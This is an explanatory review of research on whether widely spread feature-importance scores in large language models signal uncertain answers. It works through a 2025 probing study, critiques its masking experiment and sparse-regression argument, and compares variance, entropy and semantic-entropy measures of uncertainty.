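# Feature-importance dispersion as a signal of uncertain responses in large language models

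## What importance scores, spread and uncertainty are

A large language model answers a question by turning the text into numbers, changing those numbers over many layers, then picking the next piece of text. Researchers can work backwards from an answer to estimate how much each internal number contributed to it. A handful of numbers may account for nearly all of the answer, or thousands may each contribute a little. Feature-importance dispersion, or spread for short, measures how widely these contributions are distributed.

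Interest in spread as a sign of uncertain answers is based largely on one result. *Response Uncertainty and Probe Modeling* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that when a model's answers to a question vary between attempts, more of its internal features count as important. Whether that result holds up depends on several ideas that are easy to confuse.

### From a question to a sampled year

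The study includes a question similar to "In what year did George Washington die?" Software first splits such a question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the study, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state.

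In each layer, attention heads and a feed-forward network add updates to the hidden state. Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted sum of their transformed vectors. This is how information about "Washington" can reach the end of the question, where the model has to produce a year. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to get its update. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use "neuron" only for the numbers that the nonlinear function outputs.

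Leaving aside a rescaling step called normalisation, the last hidden state at a position is therefore a plain sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $a_\ell$ is what the attention heads of layer $\ell$ add, and $m_\ell$ is what its feed-forward network adds. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this view central to their field because it lets researchers break a computation into separate contributions.

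To choose the next token, the model multiplies the last hidden state by a set of weights for each token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a single number called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so sampling can give different answers to the same question. The model then appends the chosen token to the text and runs again. A year can take more than one token. The Llama 3 tokeniser groups digits in threes, so 1799 becomes "179" and "9", and 1796 differs from it only in the second token. The examples below treat each year as a single token.

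### Importance scores

An importance score is a numerical estimate of how much one unit contributed to a given output. A unit can be anything that receives a score, such as a coordinate of the hidden state, a neuron, an attention head, or an input token.

Suppose the last hidden state had only four coordinates. The logit for "1799" would then be

$$z = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + w_3h_3 + w_4h_4$$

and the natural score for unit $i$ is its term in the sum, $w_ih_i$. The table works this out for two invented hidden states.

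| Unit | Weight for "1799" | State A | Score in A | State B | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Logit | | | 10.0 | | 10.0 |

Both states give a logit of 10. In state A, unit 1 supplies 90% of it and the scores are concentrated. In state B no unit supplies more than 30%, so the scores are diffuse. Note that unit 4 has the largest value in state B but not the largest score, because its weight is small. A unit can be very active and still matter little to this particular output. (Scores can also be negative, when a unit pushes the logit down. The toy example avoids that complication, but real models do not.)

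*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) applies the same arithmetic to real models as they recall facts, dividing the output logits among individual attention heads and neurons.

In a linear example, all the standard scoring methods agree. One approach multiplies each unit's value by the gradient, the rate at which the logit changes as the unit changes, which here is the weight. Another sets the unit to zero and measures how far the logit falls. Removing unit 1 lowers the logit from 10 to 1 in state A, but only from 10 to 7 in state B. A third approach, relevance propagation, is a family of methods that pass the output score backwards layer by layer while keeping the total constant. It would also give the numbers in the table. Wang and colleagues used AttnLRP, a method from this family.

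The agreement no longer holds once attention weights, nonlinear functions and normalisation come between the unit and the output. Barez and colleagues warn that different attribution methods can explain the same prediction in substantially different ways, and that some are insensitive to the model's parameters. An importance score in a real transformer is therefore an estimate that needs checking.

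### Response uncertainty, and why it is not correctness

Response uncertainty is how much a model's answers to one question vary, or how evenly the model divides probability among possible answers. Imagine ten samples for Washington:

1799, 1799, 1799, 1796, 1799, 1799, 1799, 1799, 1799, 1799

and ten for an obscure officer of the same period:

1771, 1804, 1788, 1799, 1812, 1793, 1780, 1806, 1765, 1790

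Both lists are invented. Response uncertainty is low for Washington and high for the officer, and you can see this without knowing when either man died. Wang and colleagues did much the same with real answers, typically 20 per question, and used the variance of those answers as the default measure of uncertainty.

Correctness is judged against a reference answer, and a model can be wrong without being uncertain or uncertain without being wrong. If all ten samples for Washington had been 1796, the uncertainty would be zero and every answer would be wrong. The scattered answers about the officer, however, may well include the right year. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates uncertainty from correctness, defining uncertainty as the dispersion of the model's predictive state, which has no ground truth of its own. In one of its examples,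 a small Qwen model's sampled answers to a maths question agree and are wrong, while the hidden state lies near a direction associated with uncertainty. Researchers look inside the model in the hope of finding signs of uncertainty that don't appear in the finished answers.

Diffuse scores and uncertain answers need not go together. The probability of "1799" depends on its logit compared with those of its rivals. Suppose "1799" has a logit of 10 and "1796" is the only rival. The probability of "1799" is about 99.8% if the rival's logit is 4, but about 62% if the rival's logit is 9.5. In either case, the scores for "1799" could be those of state A or state B. Any link between spread and uncertainty would therefore depend on how trained models happen to work, and only measurement can establish it.

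A probe is a small model, often a linear one, that researchers train to predict something from another model's hidden states, such as a person's year of death from the hidden state at the end of their name. If the probe does well, the hidden state contains the information in a form that a simple model can extract, but this does not show that the language model uses it.

Researchers usually grade a warning signal by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

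### The claim

The claim to test is that uncertain answers draw on more units than confident ones.

Intuitively, if training has left a firm association between Washington and 1799, a few units may produce the answer almost alone. There is no such association for the obscure officer, so the model has to infer the year from the period his name suggests, his rank, and the dates that tend to appear in similar sentences, each of which contributes only a little.

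Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) measured a related quantity in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*. They sorted the factual completions of three older models by kind. Exact recall covers correct, well-known facts that the model gives consistently. Heuristic answers come from a surface cue, as when a model places Astrid Lindgren's birth in Sweden because the name sounds Swedish. Guesses are answers of the right type that change when the question is reworded. They then blocked the attention links from the last position of the prompt to other words. In GPT-2 XL, blocking the links to the subject's name reduced the probability of a recalled fact by about 80%, and blocking those to the remaining words reduced it by 15% to 45%. For guesses, the reductions were about 40% and 50%. Recall depended mostly on the name, while guesses depended about equally on the name and the rest of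 the sentence, which fits the intuition.

Their other experiment fits the claim much less well. In causal tracing, researchers garble the subject's name, restore the model's internal state at a single position and layer, and measure how much of the lost probability comes back. Recalled facts showed a clear peak in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, but guesses also had a peak, in the late layers at the end of the prompt. The heuristic answers, which were confident by construction, showed no decisive position. On this measure, a confident group looks diffuse and an unconfident group looks concentrated, the reverse of what the claim predicts. This evidence is limited because the results are averages over 1,000 prompts per group, which can smear out sharp peaks that fall in different places, and because they concern locations in the network rather than coordinates of one hidden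 state. Still, they make it hard to treat the claim as obvious.

It could also fail for a more basic reason, which is that a model can guess from a single strong cue. Suppose the model extracts only "American, eighteenth century" about the officer, and one unit carries that information. That unit would raise the logits of fifty years by similar amounts. The sampled answers would scatter, but the importance scores for each answer would concentrate on that one unit. This is a thought experiment, but nothing about transformers rules it out.

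A strong cue can also point to one specific wrong answer. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created such cues deliberately in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They invented 20,000 people and tied surnames to attributes such as birth city, with a strength adjustable from 0 (the surname carried no information) to 1 (the surname determined the attribute). They trained models on part of the data and tested several detectors of false answers, including probes and measures based on the model's output probabilities. As the strength rose to 0.9, the detectors' AUROC fell sharply. The researchers also found a similar pattern outside this artificial setup when they tested models including GPT-5 on factual questions. The more often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, the more consistently the models repeated that answer over ten tries,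 even when it was wrong.

Cases like these limit how useful the claim could be, because even if spread tracked uncertainty perfectly, it would miss errors that the model makes with full confidence. They do not contradict the claim, since the answers are confident and may well rest on few units. Nobody computed importance scores in these experiments, so the number of units is a guess based on how the data were built.

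### Spread within one answer and between answers

"Draws on more units" can mean two things. Within-answer spread is how spread out the scores are for one answer, as in the table above. Between-answer spread is how much the important units differ across sampled answers to the same question.

An example shows that they can disagree. Suppose the hidden state at the end of the question is (2, 2, 2, 2). This state is the same for every sample, because randomness enters only when the model picks a token. Suppose also that the weights are (4, 1, 0, 0) for "1799" and (0, 0, 4, 1) for "1796". The scores are then (8, 2, 0, 0) for "1799" and (0, 0, 8, 2) for "1796". Both logits are 10, so if these are the only candidates, the model gives each a probability of 50%. Each answer's logit comes from only two units, with 80% from one of them, though the two answers together use all four units.

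Wang and colleagues, who ran the Washington experiment, explain their finding with a theoretical argument about this kind of case. They reason that varied answers probably trace back to different important features, so the combined set of important features grows. That is plausible, but it does not imply that the scores for any single answer become more diffuse. In the example, each answer's scores stay concentrated, but averaging them over the two answers gives (4, 1, 4, 1), which is much flatter than the scores for either answer.

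The difference also matters in practice, because only within-answer spread could give a warning from a single answer. Liang and colleagues separate uncertainty estimates that need only one run of the model from those that need repeated sampling, and between-answer spread is in the second group. Anyone who has already collected twenty answers can simply check whether they agree.

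## The experiment linking uncertain answers to more important features

Wang and colleagues had tried to train probes to predict the prices of Amazon fashion products from a language model's hidden states, but the probes learned nothing useful. When they asked GPT-4 for the same prices, its answers were highly inconsistent, though it answered reliably on tasks where other researchers had trained good probes. They suspected that probes fail on the same questions that models answer inconsistently. They tested this idea on six models, then used importance scores to look for a reason.

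### Consistent answers go with accurate probes

The questions came from six datasets that Gurnee and Tegmark built for *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). Three contain the death years of 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, the release years of 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and the publication years of 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. The other three contain the latitude and longitude of 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City.

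Gurnee and Tegmark had already shown that linear probes can recover much of this information from the hidden states of Llama 2 models, though accuracy varies widely between datasets. They measured accuracy by R², the share of variation in the true values that the probe's predictions account for. With the 70-billion-parameter model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world but only 0.36 for places in New York.

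Wang and colleagues used newer models with extra training in following instructions, ranging from 8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, they went through five steps:

1. Ask the model the same question many times, typically 20, with a prompt such as "Return the death year of George Washington", and compute the variance of its answers.
2. Sort all the items in the dataset from the highest variance to the lowest.
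3. Cut the sorted list into overlapping windows. For Llama 3.1 8B, each window holds 6,000 items and starts 1,000 items after the previous one. Models with longer hidden-state vectors get windows of 8,000 or 12,000, because a probe with more inputs needs more examples.
4. Train a separate probe on each window to predict the true year or location from the last token's hidden state, which they took from layer 25 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B.
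5. Compute the correlation, across windows, between the average variance of the answers and the accuracy of the probe on test items.

The probe is a ridge regression. It finds the weights $W$ that minimise

$$\|Y - DW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2$$

where $Y$ holds the true values, each row of $D$ is one item's hidden state, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. A fifth of each window served as the test set, and the reported accuracy is an average over five random splits.

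The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare how the windows rank on the two measures. A value of −1 means that every drop in uncertainty comes with a rise in the probe's R².

| Dataset | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 72B | Mistral 24B | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | −0.98 | −0.88 | −0.83 | −0.92 | −0.95 | −0.99 |
| Artworks | −0.99 | −0.93 | −0.93 | −0.94 | −0.97 | −0.97 |
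| News | −0.71 | −0.98 | −0.67 | −0.68 | −0.90 | −0.99 |
| New York | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.96 | −0.99 | −0.99 | −0.88 |
| USA | −0.98 | – | −0.94 | – | −0.87 | −0.96 |
| World | −0.92 | −0.91 | −0.74 | −0.97 | −0.98 | −0.99 |

All 34 correlations are negative and most are very strong. The two blanks are cases where the model answered almost every question consistently, leaving no uncertainty to compare. World had a milder form of the same problem, so Wang and colleagues used only its 20,000 most uncertain items.

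The weakest results are for news headlines with the two Qwen models. Kendall's coefficient, a stricter measure based on pairs of windows, is only −0.41 for Qwen 72B, so about 70% of the pairs are in the expected order. Using variance to measure uncertainty may explain the weakness. When Wang and colleagues instead used entropy, which depends on how often each answer occurs and ignores how far apart the years are, the headline correlations were at least 0.81 in size for every model on either coefficient.

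The relationship looks closer to a straight line with entropy than with variance. On the three date datasets, Pearson correlations with R² range from −0.89 to −0.99 for entropy but only from −0.07 to −0.73 for variance. So the variance of the answers is good for ranking items, but its size is a poor guide to how well a probe will do.

The result also held across four wordings of the prompt. On the historical figures, Wang and colleagues found Spearman correlations between −0.78 and −0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation stayed fairly stable at sampling temperatures from 0.1 to 1 (higher temperatures make sampling more random), but became unreliable at extreme temperatures, with very small windows and with complex prompts.

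The correlations do look more precise than they are, because the windows overlap so much. The historical figures yield about 32 windows of 6,000, but neighbouring windows share 5,000 items, and only six windows fit into the list without overlapping. Since each probe sees mostly the same people as the one before, accuracy changes smoothly from window to window, and a smooth curve can easily produce a coefficient close to −1. New York is worse. With 19,838 items and windows of 12,000, there is room for eight windows, any two of which have at least 5,000 items in common. Yet this is where Qwen 72B reaches a perfect −1.00 when Spearman correlation replaces R² as the measure of the probe's accuracy. (Wang and colleagues may have used other settings here, since eight windows without ties cannot produce the Kendall coefficient of −0.96 that they report for the same model and dataset with R².)

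Because the windows overlap, the 32 windows can't be treated as 32 independent observations. But overlap doesn't create a trend in any particular direction. Even six separate windows in perfect order would be decent evidence, because six values fall into one given order by chance only once in 720 times.

R² also depends on how varied the true answers are, which is a harder problem to assess. Suppose a probe's typical error is 50 years. If the true death years in a window have a standard deviation of 200 years, R² is 1 − 50²/200², or about 0.94. If the standard deviation is 60 years, the same error gives an R² of about 0.31. Sorting by variance could easily produce windows with different ranges of dates. The bias may even work against the finding, because a model is more likely to be centuries out about an ancient ruler than about a modern politician. The most uncertain windows therefore probably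 cover a wider range of dates, which would raise their R². Wang and colleagues don't report the ranges. Their second accuracy measure, the Spearman correlation between predicted and true values, gives similar results but has a related weakness, since it is harder to put people in order when they all died within a few decades of each other.

The correlation is probably real, but it has a simple explanation that does not involve the number of important features. If the hidden state contains little information about when someone died, a probe cannot extract the year and the rest of the model cannot answer consistently. Some missing information of this kind would produce every negative number in the table.

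It can't fully explain response uncertainty, though. Wang and colleagues found the close match between probes and answers only in instruction-tuned models. In base models, which lack that extra training, the answers were often disorganised even when a probe could predict the year well. A model can therefore hold the information and still give scattered answers, which is a reason to look at how it uses the hidden state.

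### Removing the low-scored coordinates

Wang and colleagues used AttnLRP to score each of the 4,096 coordinates of the layer-25 hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B by its contribution to the model's answer.

They then kept the highest-scoring coordinates, set the rest to zero, and gave the result to a probe. If the probe still predicts the year well, it must be using coordinates that also matter to the model's own answer. On the historical figures, a probe trained on complete hidden states had about the same R² with the top 30% of coordinates as with all of them.

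Zeroing most of a vector produces an input unlike anything the probe met in training, so its accuracy can fall even if the missing coordinates held nothing useful. Wang and colleagues therefore also retrained the probe on the reduced vectors, a procedure known as remove-and-retrain. The top 20% was then enough for a good fit. It was also enough in Llama 2, which they used as a second model because AttnLRP did not support Llama 3.1 70B. (They give the size of this Llama 2 model as 13 billion parameters in one place and 14 billion in another.)

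The retraining test may have a flaw. AttnLRP scores each item separately, so the pattern of zeros presumably differs between items. If answers in the 1790s tend to keep one set of coordinates and answers in the 1920s another, a retrained probe could learn to predict the date partly from which coordinates are zero. The surviving values would then appear to hold all the necessary information when the pattern of zeros had supplied some of it. The test with the original probe is less vulnerable to this because that probe was not trained on inputs with zeroed coordinates.

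Wang and colleagues then compared confident answers with uncertain ones, which the earlier tests had not done. They made three subsets of 5,000 items with low, medium and high response uncertainty, and measured how many coordinates the probe needed on each subset to perform roughly as well as it did with the complete hidden state.

| Dataset | Accuracy measure | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
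|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | R² | top 20% (819 coordinates) | top 40% (1,638) |
| Figures | Spearman correlation | top 5% (205) | top 10% (410) |
| Artworks | Spearman correlation | top 5% (205) | top 30% (1,229) |

This is the central evidence for the claim that uncertain answers draw on more features. In two places, Wang and colleagues say that the "high-certainty" subset requires more features, but the context makes clear that they mean high uncertainty. The difference is in the predicted direction all three times, and Wang and colleagues report the same conclusion after sorting the items by entropy. But the comparison covers only two datasets and one model, leaving out the other five models in the earlier table. Wang and colleagues also did not divide the items by uncertainty in the Llama 2 check.

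The percentages are approximate because Wang and colleagues give no numerical rule for when two accuracies count as similar, so each figure depends on a judgement about where a curve levels off. R² requires far more coordinates than Spearman correlation, but this gap may have benign explanations. When Gurnee and Tegmark compressed hidden states to a few dimensions, they also found that the order of the predictions recovered quickly while R² lagged behind. They reasoned that the model represents time on its own scale, and that the probe needs extra parameters to convert this to calendar years. Zeroing coordinates can also shift every prediction by the same amount, such as 40 years too early, which lowers R² without changing the order.

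### Why the result is not yet a measurement of spread

The table shows how many coordinates a probe needs, not how widely the importance scores are distributed. Wang and colleagues infer that spread from the probe's performance. They had the scores and could have summarised the spread directly, for example with an entropy or a Gini coefficient, which measure how unevenly a total is shared out, but they report no such number.

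The inference can fail in a simple case. Suppose a hidden state has four coordinates and a probe uses only the second. A confident answer has importance scores of (9.0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and an uncertain one has (2.4, 2.8, 2.5, 2.3). For the confident answer, the second coordinate ranks second, so the probe needs the top half of the coordinates. For the uncertain answer, it ranks first, so the top quarter is enough. By this test, the confident answer would seem to rely on more features, even though its scores are much more concentrated.

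The problem in this artificial example is general. Keeping the top 20% always keeps 819 coordinates, whether they account for 99% of the total score or 30%. The test depends only on the ranking of the scores and how well that ranking matches what the probe uses. If uncertain items need more coordinates, their scores could be more spread out, or the ranking could be a worse match for what the probe uses.

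There is good reason to expect a worse match when the model is wrong, because AttnLRP scores the coordinates by their contribution to the answer the model gave, while the probe has to predict the true answer. When the model is right, these are the same year. If an officer died in 1788 but the model answers 1804, the highest-scoring coordinates are those that contributed most to 1804, and the information that points to 1788 may be elsewhere. The probe would then need a larger share of the coordinates to reach that information, even if a few units had produced the wrong answer almost alone.

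The high-uncertainty subset very likely contains more wrong answers, since twenty answers that give different years can't all be right. So the result may partly or entirely reflect errors rather than uncertainty.

This is the most serious objection to the design because it predicts the observed pattern even without a difference in spread. Comparing only items the model answered correctly would help test it, but Wang and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

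Later work suggests that such a comparison would be worthwhile. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) looked for internal signs of uncertainty and correctness in two models answering multiple-choice questions. It examined sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in the hidden state that a second network learns so that only a few are active at once. In one model, 700 features were associated with uncertainty alone, 255 with wrong answers alone, and 102 with both. In the other, the numbers were 7,766, 3,778 and 934. Uncertainty and error are therefore associated with partly different features, and a difference between two subsets that vary in both could come from either.

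Wang and colleagues also do not state which of the sampled answers they scored. This matters for uncertain items, because each answer could have its own ranking of coordinates, but makes no difference for consistent ones. They also do not specify whether they ranked scores by absolute value or put negative scores last. If they put negative scores last, the test would discard coordinates that counted strongly against the chosen year, and these could be the ones that hold information about a rival year.

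It is also unclear which probe the experiment used. The paper describes the method as using a single probe trained on the whole dataset, but its discussion of the results refers to probes trained on the high-uncertainty and low-uncertainty subsets. The choice of probe affects how far the paper's theory can explain the result.

### The theoretical argument

Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of why uncertain answers should go with poor probes. It has three steps:

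1. Any single answer depends on a small set of important features.
2. Different answers to the same question probably depend on different sets, so the union of the sets grows as the answers become more varied.
3. A regression that has to use more features is harder to learn from a limited number of examples.

The paper cites earlier research on sparsity in neural networks, including *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), to support the idea that few features matter. That study used relevance propagation to score whole attention heads and found that most of them could be removed. But heads write to the hidden state, and a model could need only a few heads while still using most of the coordinates they write to. The masking results don't show extreme sparsity either, since matching the full R² took 20% to 40% of the coordinates.

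The union step concerns how the important features differ between answers. If two answers each depended on 819 coordinates and shared none, their union would contain 1,638. This matches the increase in the table, even though each answer would still depend on only 819. If Wang and colleagues scored one answer per item, as their method suggests, their experiment could not have detected this kind of growth. They never compute the union or check how much the important features for two answers to the same question overlap.

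In the paper's example, the overlap could be very large, because 1799 and 1796 share the first token "179" in Llama 3 models. When the model generates that token, the two answers have the same hidden state and logit, so their importance scores are identical. Only the scores for the last digit can differ. An item whose answers range over several centuries would be a better example for the argument.

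For the last step, Wang and colleagues use a bound from the theory of sparse regression. With high probability, they write,

$$L(\hat w) - \hat L(\hat w) \le C\sigma^2\sqrt{\frac{s\log d}{n}}$$

Here $\hat L(\hat w)$ is the probe's error on its training examples and $L(\hat w)$ is its expected error on new ones, so the left side measures how much worse the probe does on new examples. On the right, $n$ is the number of examples, $d$ is the number of coordinates, $s$ is the number of useful coordinates, $\sigma^2$ reflects noise, and $C$ is a constant.

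For Llama 3.1 8B, $d$ is 4,096. If the low-uncertainty items need 20% of the coordinates, $s$ is 819, and if the high-uncertainty items need 40%, $s$ is 1,638. With everything else equal, doubling $s$ multiplies the bound on the gap between training error and true error by √2, an increase of about 41%.

These values of $s$ are too large for the theory, however. The bound assumes that $s$ is much smaller than $d$, but here it is a fifth or two-fifths of $d$. According to van de Geer and Bühlmann's *On the conditions used to prove oracle results for the Lasso* (2009), guarantees of this type are easy to justify when $s$ is well below $\sqrt{n/\log d}$, which is about 27 for a window of 6,000 items. The probe would have to depend on a couple of dozen coordinates at most, but the masking experiment suggests that it depends on hundreds.

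The formula also differs from the usual result. Wang and colleagues cite a 2011 book by Bühlmann and van de Geer. According to *Lasso Meets Horseshoe* (2017), a survey of sparse regression, the book's theorem compares the prediction error of a method called the lasso with the error achievable by knowing in advance which features matter. It does not describe the gap between training error and true error. In the version that van de Geer and Bühlmann prove in their 2009 paper, the bound on squared prediction error is proportional to $s\log d/n$, without a square root, so doubling $s$ would double the bound. This changes the size of the predicted effect but not its direction.

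The mismatch between the lasso and the probe is more damaging. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which drives many of them to exactly zero. This lets it ignore useless features, which is why its error bound includes the number of useful ones. Ng's *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* showed that, for a related method with the same penalty, the number of training examples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks them but rarely makes any of them zero.

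The number of important coordinates, $s$, should not matter to ridge regression, as a rotation of the hidden-state space illustrates. Suppose a single coordinate predicts the year perfectly. A rotation can spread the same information over all 4,096 coordinates, raising $s$ from 1 to 4,096. The ridge penalty depends only on the length of the weight vector, which a rotation doesn't change, so the probe makes exactly the same predictions as before. The lasso would generally do worse after the rotation.

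What does matter to ridge regression is how the hidden states vary. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011), in *Random design analysis of ridge regression*, express this through an effective dimension. The version that appears in the classical analysis, which treats the inputs as fixed, is

$$d_{2,\lambda} = \sum_j \left(\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\lambda}\right)^2$$

where $\lambda_j$ measures how much the inputs vary along their $j$-th principal direction and $\lambda$ is the penalty. A direction with a lot of variation adds almost 1 to the total, and a direction with very little adds almost nothing. If $\lambda$ is 1 and three directions have values of 9, 1 and 0.1, their contributions are 0.81, 0.25 and 0.008, which makes an effective dimension of about 1.07. The part of the prediction error that comes from noise is at most $\sigma^2 d_{2,\lambda}/n$, and the penalty adds a further error by shrinking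 the weights.

The simpler explanation of the correlations is that the hidden states of obscure people may contain less information about their death years. More of the variation in the true years would then be noise that the probe can't predict, so the noise term $\sigma^2$ would go up and the probe would do worse, even if the number of important coordinates stayed the same. Uncertain items could also have a higher effective dimension, which would be closer to what Wang and colleagues propose, but they did not measure it.

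The bound is even less relevant if the masking experiment used one probe for the whole dataset. That probe would have a single set of weights and a single value of $s$, so a bound on its overall error could not explain why one subset needs more coordinates than another.

These objections undermine the explanation but not the observations, since neither the correlations between answers and probes nor the percentages in the masking table depend on a theorem. Without a sound argument connecting the two sets of results, however, the large and varied evidence from six models cannot support the claim about importance scores. That claim has to rest on the masking experiment in Llama 3.1 8B.

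### Later work

No replication or revised version of the study appears to have come out by December 2026. Two papers address fairly similar questions, but neither measures the spread of importance scores.

Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, also applied linear regression to the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, among other models. They trained regressions to predict each layer's output from the previous layer's output, with separate versions for questions the model had answered correctly and incorrectly, and combined the results into a confidence score. On multiple-choice questions, the best version separated right from wrong answers in Llama 3.1 8B with an AUROC of 0.812, barely above the 0.809 from using the probability of the chosen answer. For Qwen3-8B the improvement was much larger, from 0.650 to 0.829. Hidden states can therefore hold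 information about errors that is not reflected in the output probability, but how much depends on the model, which is a reason for caution about a result on spread that comes from Llama 3.1 8B alone.

*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* tracked the probability of the final answer from layer to layer in five models and on 12 datasets, treating wrong predictions as more uncertain. The curves for certain and uncertain predictions were similar, with abrupt rises at about the same layers, although there was some evidence that more capable models may handle uncertainty differently. If uncertain answers came from a slow accumulation of many weak cues, one might expect their probability to rise more gradually. The result does not contradict Wang and colleagues, since an abrupt rise within one layer could come from a few coordinates or from hundreds, but it suggests that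 any difference in spread would be hard to see without scoring individual units.

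## Separating confident answers from uncertain ones

Researchers need to decide which answers are uncertain before they can test whether those answers have more widely spread importance scores. Wang and colleagues ranked questions by the variance of the sampled answers. Other measures can rank the same questions quite differently, and some work only for certain kinds of answer.

### Measuring disagreement

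Suppose a model gives $N$ numerical answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$ to the same question, with mean $\bar y$. Their variance is

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - \bar y)^2$$

Entropy depends instead on how often each distinct answer occurs. If $\hat p_a$ is the share of samples that give answer $a$, then

$$H = -\sum_a \hat p_a \ln \hat p_a$$

This is zero when all the answers agree and $\ln N$ when they all differ. The table compares the two measures on ten invented answers for each of three people.

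| Person | Sampled death years | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 1799 nine times, 1796 once | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Obscure officer | Ten different years from 1765 to 1812 | 211 | 2.30 |
| Ancient ruler | 323 BC five times, AD 323 five times | 104,329 | 0.69 |

The answers for the ruler have almost 500 times the variance of the answers for the officer, even though they disagree only about the era. A few errors like this can dominate an average. Entropy ranks the officer as more uncertain, but it ignores the distance between answers. Four answers of 1798, 1799, 1800 and 1801 have an entropy of 1.39, twice the ruler's, though they are nearly the same. When the answers are years, entropy is the better main measure and variance is a useful check.

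Variance and entropy both need adjusting for coordinates. Longitudes of 179.9° and −179.9° are only about 20 km apart in Fiji, but an even mix of the two has a variance above 32,000. The average squared distance over the Earth's surface avoids this problem. Researchers have to round coordinates before computing entropy, or 40.71 and 40.7128 will count as different answers.

Free text is harder because "10 cents" and "$0.10" mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which groups the sampled answers by meaning before computing the entropy. Two answers go into the same cluster if each implies the other, as judged by a second model. The probability of a cluster $c$ for question $x$ is the total probability of the sampled answers in it, divided by the total for all the sampled answers:

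$$SE = -\sum_c p(c\mid x)\ln p(c\mid x), \qquad p(c\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{s\in c}p(s\mid x)}{\sum_s p(s\mid x)}$$

If the model's probabilities are unavailable, the share of answers in each cluster can replace them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) found in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this simpler version worked about as well.

In another of their examples, a model asked when a television service launched sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The clustering step separated the two answers, so the model appeared uncertain even though all its answers gave the same year. Extracting the year from each answer would have prevented the mistake and made clustering unnecessary.

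Clustering errors could also create a false link between entropy and the spread of importance scores. *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) notes that the reliability of automatic judges varies with the form of the answers, including their length. If a judge misses more matches between long answers, their estimated entropy will be too high. If long answers also have more diffuse importance scores for an unrelated reason, spread would seem to track uncertainty when both spread and estimated entropy were tracking length.

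Multiple-choice questions need no sampling at all. The model's probabilities for the four option letters, rescaled to add up to one, give an entropy directly:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{4}p_i\ln p_i$$

Probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17, and probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 1.28. The maximum for four probabilities is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

Token entropy applies the same formula to the model's whole vocabulary each time it generates a token, and the results are usually averaged over the answer. It takes little compute but mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the wording. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) adds that most of its value comes from a long tail of irrelevant tokens. Averaging can understate uncertainty even when the answer is just a year. In Llama 3, 1799 and 1796 share their first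 token, so all the uncertainty between them falls on the second, and averaging over the two tokens halves it.

| Measure | Best suited to | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Variance or average squared distance | Years, coordinates | 10 to 20 sampled answers |
| Entropy over distinct answers | Years, rounded coordinates, other short answers | 10 to 20 sampled answers |
| Semantic entropy | Free text | 10 to 20 sampled answers, plus comparisons of meaning |
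| Option entropy | Multiple choice | One run of the model |
| Token entropy | One-token answers, rough screening | One generated answer |

Comparing the meanings of ten answers takes up to 90 judgements per question, because the answers form 45 pairs and each pair is checked in both directions. In the experiments for *SENECA* (2026), a study of entropy estimation from small samples, clustering ran for about three days on a CPU, while everything else took a few hours.

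### How many answers to sample

Ten identical answers are weaker evidence of confidence than they look. A model that gives something other than its usual answer 26% of the time will still produce ten identical answers in about one case in twenty. With twenty samples, the same is true of a model that gives a different answer 14% of the time.

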